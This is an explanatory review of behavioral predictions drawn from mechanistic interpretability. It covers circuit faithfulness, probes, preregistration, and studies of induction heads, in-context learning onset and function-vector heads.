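# Behavioral predictions from mechanistic interpretability and how they fared

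## What counts as predicting behavior from a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the internal parts that produce it. Developers design a language model's training procedure, but they don't specify the steps by which the trained network writes text. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network writes good text, and researchers try to work out the steps afterwards. A mechanistic account is a claim about which internal parts produce a behavior, and by what steps. Predicting behavior is a central aim of this research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical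 goal.

### The parts and the tools

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unhelpful" may enter as "un" and "helpful". Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the token "bank", the stream begins with information about the word alone, and later layers may add that the sentence concerns a river. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons. Because these contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one and measure the difference.

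An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, and many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as a neuron that might be active on both Korean text and cooking recipes. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in a network's activations that they take to represent one concept each. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in chat models that helps cause them to refuse harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders are secondary networks that produce many candidate features by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

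A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out one behavior, such as the heads and MLPs with which a model picks "Mary" over "John". Researchers find and test circuits by intervening on the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component, or fixes its activation at zero or at its average. If the model stops preferring "Mary" when a head is ablated, the head mattered for that behavior. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" toward "Rome", the patched activation holds something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering adds a feature direction during a run to change the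 output. For example, adding the refusal direction pushes a chat model toward refusing.

### From an account to an expected behavior

An invented circuit shows how such an account leads to an expectation. Suppose a small language model writes ")" after "(see page 4" and "]" after "[see page 4". A researcher studies five hundred texts with one open bracket each and finds that, at the last token, an attention head attends to the most recent opening bracket and copies its type into the residual stream. Two neurons in the next layer read that type. One raises the score of ")" and the other raises the score of "]".

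The researcher then considers "(see the list [page 4] below", a kind of text not found among the five hundred. The square bracket has closed and the round one is still open, so the correct continuation is ")". But the most recent opening bracket is the square one, so if the account is right, the head will copy "square" and the model will wrongly write "]".

The account does not yield this forecast alone. The head must work on texts with two brackets as it did on texts with one. No component outside the circuit may keep track of which brackets have closed. The neurons' push must be strong enough to decide the top-ranked token, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, must deliver "[" as a token of its own. The general form of the inference is:

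mechanistic account + auxiliary assumptions → expected behavior

When the expected behavior fails to appear, it follows only that something on the left side is false.

If the model correctly writes ")", further measurement can show why the prediction failed. If the head attended to "(", the account was wrong. The head attends to the most recent bracket that is still open, and texts with a single bracket could not distinguish the two rules. If the head attended to "[" and copied "square", but another head raised the score of ")" by more, the description of the two parts still holds, but the assumption that nothing else contributed was false. If the tokenizer fused "[" with the characters after it, the input did not test the account. A researcher who blames an assumption after every failure makes the account impossible to disprove, so it is better to write down the assumptions, with a check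 for each, before running the test.

### Four conditions

A behavioral prediction is a statement about a model's outputs that follows from a claim about its internals. It must concern behavior that the researchers did not use to find the mechanism, and it must have been possible for it to turn out false. It must also be comparable with a black-box baseline, which is a prediction made from inputs, outputs or training data without looking inside the model.

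A prediction should cover new behavior because many accounts can fit the same observations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same network behavior, and several interpretations of a single circuit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from translation into Spanish, in which every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine article "el" then fits two descriptions equally well, "the person is a doctor" and "the person is male", but only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two because they lead to different articles, whereas more examples like the training data would fit both.

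*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which an explanation is valid mechanistic interpretability only if it yields testable predictions. Lee and colleagues take up an earlier criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heatmaps and similar pictures build intuition without putting any claim to a test it could fail. They think causal methods do better, but not well enough. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviors, and the same intervention may affect the model's behavior on one input but not on a similar one, so it is unclear what result would count against the feature's supposed role.

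The black-box baseline bears on a belief that motivates much of the field. Sharkey and colleagues hold that accurate prediction in new scenarios is difficult, "arguably impossible", without an understanding of the internals. In the bracket example, someone who had seen only outputs might guess that the model repeats whichever type of bracket it met last. If that guess matched the model on as many nested texts as the circuit did, the mechanism would have added nothing to the forecast, even if the researcher had described it correctly. Barez and colleagues propose a way to measure the addition. People predict a model's behavior on held-out inputs, some with an explanation and some without one, and the utility of the explanation is

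P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Such comparisons are rare. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and selective reporting of examples among the field's ongoing problems. Sharkey and colleagues call evaluation on tasks that weren't cherry-picked "relatively uncommon".

### Faithfulness scores, later explanations and probes

Sharkey and colleagues reduce the validation of a hypothesis to whether it makes "good predictions about the neural network's behavior". The checks they list cover both the network's outputs and its internal activity. For example, researchers may use a hypothesis to handcraft an input that fools the network, or a person or another model may use a feature's description to guess where the feature will be active. A correct guess about a feature's activity supports the description, but it is not a prediction about outputs.

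Circuit studies commonly report faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs when researchers ablate the rest of the network. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, explain the test with the sentence about John and Mary. They replace activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink, and check whether the circuit still favors "Mary". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the whole model's performance, using 70 example sentences for the task with names. Because the search selected circuits that met this threshold, meeting it was not an additional test. Average scores can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) in which performance varied so much within a task that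 a circuit could approximate the model well on average but poorly on any single input.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the more faithful of two circuits behaves worse on held-out prompts. They applied four automatic discovery methods to four language-model tasks and compared pairs of the resulting circuits, matched for size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's (the negative KL divergence, a standard measure). On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer or, in a task about years, an acceptable one. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the held-out prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

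The choice of ablation made a large difference. In the year task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Among circuits that Geng and colleagues built by editing a known one, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when activations from other prompts replaced the excluded signals, and in 53.4% when zeros replaced them. In those zero-ablation reversals, the favored circuit was on average about 25 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the altered surroundings in which an isolated circuit runs. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings, though they had chosen those 100 cases for persistence. Some reversals may also occur because the two measures differ in kind, since the size of a shift in probabilities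 doesn't determine whether the answer changes. Even the held-out measure is a weak test of prediction, because the test prompts belong to the same task and the circuit still runs with the rest of the network replaced.

An explanation of behavior that researchers have already observed is not yet a prediction. Hilton and colleagues (2020), for example, explained why a network controlling a reinforcement-learning agent sometimes fell short of the maximum reward, and Sharkey and colleagues count this work as validation. Such an explanation may be right and may help with repairs, but the researchers already knew of the failures. It becomes a prediction when it names other inputs on which the agent should fail in the same way.

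A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy means the information is present. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. In the bracket model, a probe might recover the length of the text from the residual stream although the circuit never uses it. If long texts happened to contain more nested brackets, the probe would predict errors, perhaps usefully, without explaining how they arise, and its predictions would fail on short texts with nested brackets. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers should not assign a meaning to a component until matched interventions support one, even if a probe can read information from it and ablating it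 changes behavior.

Overstatement of this kind appears to be common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes causal claims based on probing alone in a checklist of errors. It also reports ratings of up to 186 claims. Four of the raters were language models, and they judged that between 34.4% and 50.5% of the claims they rated went beyond what the method could support. These rates are rough because the raters agreed only moderately.

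### The timing of a prediction

Knowing when researchers committed to a prediction makes it easier to check whether it concerned new behavior and whether it could have failed. The strictest standard for timing is that the prediction was written down before the test. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, the researchers committed every confirmatory metric, threshold and directional prediction to version control before the relevant data existed or had been read. Their ledger lists failures as well as successes. They observed two of the seven applicable "falsifiers", results they had named in advance as refutations. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) likewise registers the main predictions for its interventions and labels controls added during revision as post hoc.

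Some papers draw finer distinctions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a separate label for analyses that the researchers thought of late but for which they decided how they would interpret the result before seeing it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts a prediction as frozen before scoring if the researchers computed it from each model's own features before they had any score comparing the new models. It presents statements they formulated after seeing a result as descriptions, not tests.

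Registration can also guard against faulty auxiliary assumptions. The ledger in *Natural Ungrokking* marks predictions as passed, failed or unscorable. It uses the third label when an instrument or an intervention failed a validity check. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* similarly marks one registered test as unscorable because its sanity check did no better than always naming the most frequent answer. The fused token in the bracket example would also belong in the unscorable category.

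In the middle grade, a paper gives the prediction as the reason for the experiment but offers no dated record of it. For instance, Wang and colleagues (2023) used their account of how a model chooses between two names to construct inputs that should mislead the model. The weakest grade is reconstruction, in which someone notices that an account would have implied an observation already on record.

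Most published cases probably fall in the middle grade, but the evidence for this is indirect and does not include a count. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers go through several rounds of hypothesis and experiment before they are satisfied with their description of a circuit, and that papers rarely report these rounds, presenting only the final description. A reader of such a paper can see why the experiment made sense, but cannot tell whether the stated prediction came before the result or is what remained after earlier versions failed.

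## The induction head and the sudden onset of in-context learning

Language models acquire some abilities abruptly during training. Researchers who know which mechanism produces an ability may be able to predict which networks will acquire it, and when. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tried this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* for in-context learning, a model's ability to improve by using the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They linked a sudden jump in this ability to a circuit of two attention heads. As far as they knew, theirs was the first mechanistic account of such a jump.

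### How the circuit works

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. In general, it completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B].

An attention head determines which tokens to copy from by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of every token the head can attend to. The head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

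The induction circuit starts with a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Dursley" then encodes both "Dursley" and the preceding token, "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, forms a query for "Mrs" and compares it with keys that carry the preceding token at each position. The best match is at "Dursley", so the head attends there and copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

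The rule works for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for induction heads by running models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, where knowledge of language doesn't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raised that token's score (copying).

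A single layer of attention can't ordinarily do this. A head's attention depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two tokens it compares, and before any attention, the stream at "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs". A first-layer head could find the earlier "Mrs", but copying from there would yield "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer first has to copy information about "Mrs" to the "Dursley" position. In theory, one layer can suffice if the network is exponentially wider, a result that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) credit to Sanford and colleagues in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*.

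Models can also produce the same behavior with a different pair of heads. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an earlier head that finds the previous "Mrs" and passes its position to a later head, which can then attend to the token right after it.

### The jump, and what came first

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts tokens early and late in a text:

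in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. A score of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49. (Elsewhere the paper subtracts the other way round, which makes the same quantity negative.)

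"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The final score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models do predict better, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text, before the range the score measures.

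The timing is less precise for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, saved at training steps that doubled each time. On that schedule, four of the six large models have only one snapshot inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens.

The hypothesis grew out of these observations. According to the paper's contribution notes, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, then had the idea of asking which predictions changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning. The failure of one-layer models also fits the account, but it was already known when Olsson and colleagues used it as an argument.

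Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual words in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the jump, a model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". The induction circuit should cause this error, since it copies the old continuation even when the text departs from it. They call the passage "anecdata" and don't say whether they expected the error before they saw it.

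The agreement among so many models is weaker evidence than it looks because, apart from runs that varied the dataset, they all saw the same tokens in the same order. If unusual text between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens had set off the change, every model would have changed together, whatever the mechanism. A second set of small models, trained only on books from the internet, went through the same transition, which weakens this explanation. The training settings raise a smaller doubt. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that lined up with the jump, but noted that in the small models the transition overlapped with the period when the learning rate was still rising, up to 1.5 billion tokens.

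### The smeared-key test

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues used their account to design a network that nobody would otherwise have had a reason to build. A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads because its keys carry no information about the preceding token. They changed the architecture so that the keys could. For each head h, they added one trainable number, α^h, and replaced the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

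k_j^h ← σ(α^h) · k_j^h + (1 − σ(α^h)) · k_(j−1)^h

The function σ turns α^h into a weight between 0 and 1, and at a weight of 1 the head is an ordinary one. When the weight is near 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mrs", so a query for "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley". One layer is then enough to find the right token and copy it.

The paper predicts that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the jump should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and it "perhaps might happen earlier" in models with more layers. If they are only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

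The results agreed with the main hypothesis. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had with ordinary keys. But the evidence on deeper models is thin. The discussion refers to "two-layer and larger models", but the list of training runs includes smeared-key models of only one and two layers. The prediction about deeper models was also hard to refute because it was qualified with "perhaps".

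The one-layer half of the test is a real behavioral prediction because it concerns the outputs of networks that weren't used to develop the account, and a flat score would have counted against that account. The prediction also improved on what an outsider could have guessed. Someone who knew only that deeper models show the jump and one-layer models don't would probably have blamed the lack of depth and expected the altered one-layer models to show no jump either. The test belongs in the middle grade for timing because the paper has no dated record of the prediction.

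The experiment also helps with the problem of shared data. Apart from the new keys, Olsson and colleagues trained these models exactly as they had trained the small ones. The two-layer models saw the same text but made the jump earlier, so a peculiar stretch of text can't explain it.

The inference still assumes that smearing improves in-context learning only by making induction heads possible. A mixed key describes two neighboring tokens instead of one, and a head might use that information in other ways. Smearing the queries instead would have been a useful control. It would have given the model the same extra parameter per head and similar access to neighboring tokens, but a single head still couldn't have found a token by what came before it. Olsson and colleagues don't report such a run. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning,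 and caution against strong inferences about large models.

### Removing the heads from small models

The account also implies that a trained model should lose in-context learning when its induction heads are removed. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations on the small models, covering every stage of training. Each time, they zeroed one head's output, kept the attention patterns of later heads as they were in the intact model, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. Removing a previous-token head therefore did not disrupt the induction heads that depend on it, and the measurements show what each head contributes through its own output.

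In the small models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so the gap between early and late tokens widens even though the model is worse overall. They consider the ablations strong evidence for small attention-only models but only suggestive for small models with MLPs. They ran no ablations on the large models, where the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is weaker.

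Ablating one head at a time can also hide the importance of heads that do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer in which several second-layer heads became induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others compensated. Yet when the researchers kept the strongest and removed all the others, accuracy still reached 98%.

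In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a replication that tested how closely the simple description matches what the heads do. His team replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealized versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The simple rule therefore captures most of what an induction head contributes in these models. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained even with the two-token matches, and some of it may come from the looser matching of similar words that the team also saw.

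### Why the change is abrupt

Olsson and colleagues could say which architectures would show the jump, but not when in training it would happen. Singh and colleagues looked for what determines the timing, using a simpler task. Their model received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to get the answer from the context. It first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it had learned only to choose one of the two labels in the context. Then its loss fell abruptly as induction heads formed.

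To find out what had held the model back, the researchers fixed parts of the circuit at their ideal behavior from the first training step and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Abrupt fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Abrupt fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
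| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. They illustrate the sudden onset with a toy model whose output depends on a product a·b·c, where all three factors start near zero. How fast a improves depends on b·c, which is tiny at first, so for a long time almost nothing changes. As each factor grows, it speeds up the others, and the loss drops quickly. If b and c already have their final values, a improves smoothly from the start.

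The three parts also help explain delays in the jump. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes, the jump came later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn while copying had not. Adding more labels also delayed the jump, but by slowing copying. Both results make sense, since finer distinctions among images make matching harder and a wider choice of labels makes copying harder. However, the paper gives this reasoning after showing the curves, as an explanation of them.

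Based on their account, Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary may form induction heads later, because it has more possible tokens to copy. They did not test this. They also propose that researchers could train the parts of the circuit separately to learn how a change in the data affects when induction heads form, because each part alone learns much faster than the full circuit.

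Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the timing mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model reads n item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must return that item's label. It has two attention layers and a simplified residual stream that keeps each layer's output in its own space. They proved that if all weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and each update uses the whole data distribution, then 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, however large the model is.

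In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together these form an induction head. The first (α) makes each label attend to the item before it, the second (β) makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item, and the third (γ) sends the retrieved label to the output. When they allowed only these three to change, training went almost the same way but slightly faster.

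For this reduced model, they proved that the output weight γ always emerges first, the matching weight β second and the previous-item weight α last. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up a share of that average proportional to 1/n, so the signal that trains the output weight is proportional to 1/n, and that weight takes a time proportional to n to emerge. The matching weight also depends on an untrained first layer, whose own signal is again of order 1/n. Its training signal therefore shrinks as 1/n², and the time until the complete induction head appears grows as

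t ∝ n²

for large n. Twice as many pairs should mean about four times as much training. Simulations agreed with the formula, but in the same simplified setting for which Muşat and colleagues had derived it.

### A formula for the onset in language models

Aoyama and colleagues studied the timing in models trained on ordinary text. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens from the web, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). For each model, they plotted the prefix-matching score of its best head over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the end of the flat first segment as the onset. They left out the models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed, and added six public models from the Pythia family. A regression on the resulting 35 models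 gave the number of training tokens at the onset:

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

The number of parameters made no detectable difference. Predicted and observed onsets correlated at r = .986.

For a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024, the two factors are about 50.9 and 13.9, so the formula gives roughly 0.41 billion tokens, or about 780 updates. Three training runs with these settings averaged about 0.43 billion tokens. The formula fits less well at other settings. With a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, it gives about 60 million tokens, but three runs averaged about 94 million. The correlation can still be high despite errors of this size because the onsets range from roughly ten million to several hundred million tokens.

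These comparisons mostly describe the fit, since the correlation comes from the same 35 models that determined the exponents. Aoyama and colleagues also tested the formula on held-out models by splitting the models into five groups and predicting each group from a regression on the other four. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out onsets. This shows that the pattern isn't an accident of a few runs, but the held-out models came from the same sweeps of batch and context size as the others, so the test was largely interpolation. When they repeated six of the settings with new random seeds and refitted the formula for each seed, the average batch-size exponent for the number of updates moved from −0.37 to −0.47.

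The Pythia models would have been a harder test of the formula, because a different group had trained them and their batch size of 1,024 was twice the largest in the other runs. Aoyama and colleagues could have fitted the formula only to the GPT-2-style models and used it to predict the onset in Pythia, but they included the Pythia models in the fit.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula outside its fitted range. They were trained with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per update, for which the formula predicts a jump at about 0.37 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues report a window of 2.5 to 5 billion, though Aoyama and colleagues summarize that work as finding 1 to 3 billion. The formula's prediction is several times too low for either range. The comparison is inconclusive because the learning rate in those runs rose over the first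 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million in the runs behind the formula, and because the reported ranges describe a window of change, while the formula predicts a first onset. But it does suggest that batch and context size are not enough to predict when the jump occurs under a different training recipe.

Even a perfect formula of this kind would not be a prediction from the mechanism. Its inputs are two training settings, and its constants, including the exponents 0.63 and 0.38, come from past runs rather than from the account of the two heads. It is in effect a black-box forecast of an internal event. Researchers can use the mechanism to decide what to measure, but they could have measured outputs instead. Aoyama and colleagues also did this, recording how often a model correctly completed a repeated random sequence and how highly it ranked the correct token. For a batch of 512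 and a context of 1,024, the regressions for these measures put the onset at about 0.62 billion tokens for accuracy and 0.33 billion for rank. Accuracy lags behind the change in the heads, but rank, the finer measure, reveals the change at least as early.

The law derived from the mechanism disagrees with the regression about context length. According to Muşat and colleagues, a longer context delays the induction head. In the regression, models with longer contexts need fewer updates, although each update contains more tokens. Both can be right in their own settings. Aoyama and colleagues, discussing a different synthetic task that also showed a delay, point out that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. The proof by Muşat and colleagues isolates the first effect, since their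 model learns from only one answer per sequence and each update already averages over all possible data. The description of the circuit may hold in both cases, but the assumption that a longer context only makes retrieval harder fails on ordinary text.

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur, so Aoyama and colleagues suspected that short contexts had prevented the heads from forming because such contexts contain few repeats. They tested this by holding batch and context size fixed and changing only the share of training passages with a repeated pair. More repetition produced stronger heads, and none formed at a share of 30%, but the timing of the onset did not shift significantly. They then trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Heads failed to form when either value was too low, and reliability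 mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

In a further experiment, however, the training text came from a process in which each token was independent of the one before, with repetition then imposed on it. Even when copying gave the correct next token at 90% of opportunities, no induction heads formed as measured by the prefix-matching score, though other measures showed partial signs of copying. A prediction that a model will form induction heads whenever copying lowers its loss would have been wrong.

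## Do induction heads carry most in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues did not limit their claim to small models. They proposed that induction heads may be the mechanism for "the actual majority of all in-context learning in large transformer models". On this hypothesis, large models contain circuits that work in the same way as the two-layer induction head, or in a similar way, but match loosely. They complete

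[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

where A* resembles A, and B* resembles B, in the model's internal representation. Given an English sentence and the start of its French translation, such a circuit could find the English word that is due next and raise the score of its French equivalent.

Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and only correlational for large models.

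### The premises

The case for the hypothesis rests on four premises:

1. Induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning improves.
2. Removing them from a trained model removes most of the improvement.
3. The same heads also match abstract patterns, so they can do more than repeat text.
4. Large models work as small ones do in these respects.

The evidence for abstract matching came from a few heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, each of which passed the random-sequence test for induction heads. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended across the versions to the word that came next in meaning. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These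 examples make it plausible that induction heads perform many different tasks, but they can't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on those heads.

Olsson and colleagues extrapolated from small models to large ones. They noted that large models go through a jump of the same size, but also that the jump may instead mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Other combinations of heads would then appear alongside induction heads, and larger models would have room for more of them.

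The argument also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much loss falls between early and late tokens, because this doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the measure to correlate with few-shot ability on average. If different heads support the two abilities, evidence about one does not apply to the other.

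### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the removal premise on both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which earlier work had linked to few-shot learning. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task, called a function vector. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" could answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt, if some of its heads represented the task "give the capital".

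To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average from the intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting gain for the correct answer:

score = (output for correct answer, shuffled prompt with replacement) − (output for correct answer, shuffled prompt)

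A head with a high score can restore the task by itself to some extent. The induction score, by contrast, measures prefix matching.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct but not independent. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5% to 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

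Yin and Steinhardt addressed this by ablating heads "with exclusion". When they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed the top function-vector heads, they spared any in the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and compared the effect on few-shot accuracy with that of removing random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

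Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between induction and function-vector heads widened with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

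The token-loss measure gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500 by more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads. This appears to conflict with the strong effect Olsson and colleagues found in their small models, but the two groups used different models and ablation methods, and Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that scored high as both types.

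The majority hypothesis was published three years before these tests, so the behavior they measured had played no part in forming it. If the hypothesis covers few-shot learning, it implies that removing induction heads from a large model should severely reduce few-shot accuracy. That prediction failed when Yin and Steinhardt controlled for the overlap. The error was in assuming that a mechanism behind the token-loss measure would also be the main mechanism of few-shot learning, not in the description of the induction circuit.

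However, the exclusion rule has a weakness: it excludes only the top 2% of heads, so a head at the 95th percentile for induction can still count as a function-vector head without notable induction behavior. In a model with 1,024 heads, that head would rank about 51st for induction. Some of the damage credited to function-vector heads could therefore come from their induction behavior. The same problem applies to induction heads that also score high as function-vector heads, so the rule doesn't obviously favor either side.

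### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. Many function-vector heads had scored high for induction earlier in training, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism may help the model learn the more complex function-vector one. If so, induction heads could be essential to few-shot learning even if a finished model no longer needs them.

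Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether in-context learning requires induction heads to form first. Their training method, Hapax, excludes from the loss every token that completes a repeated pair. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the model still reads the next "Mrs Dursley", but its prediction of "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Hapax and an ordinary one on the same text.

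By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Scoring fewer tokens does not explain the gap. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for a control model with the same number of tokens masked at random, and 13.3% for the Hapax model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% for prefix matching at some point in training, compared with only one in the Hapax model.

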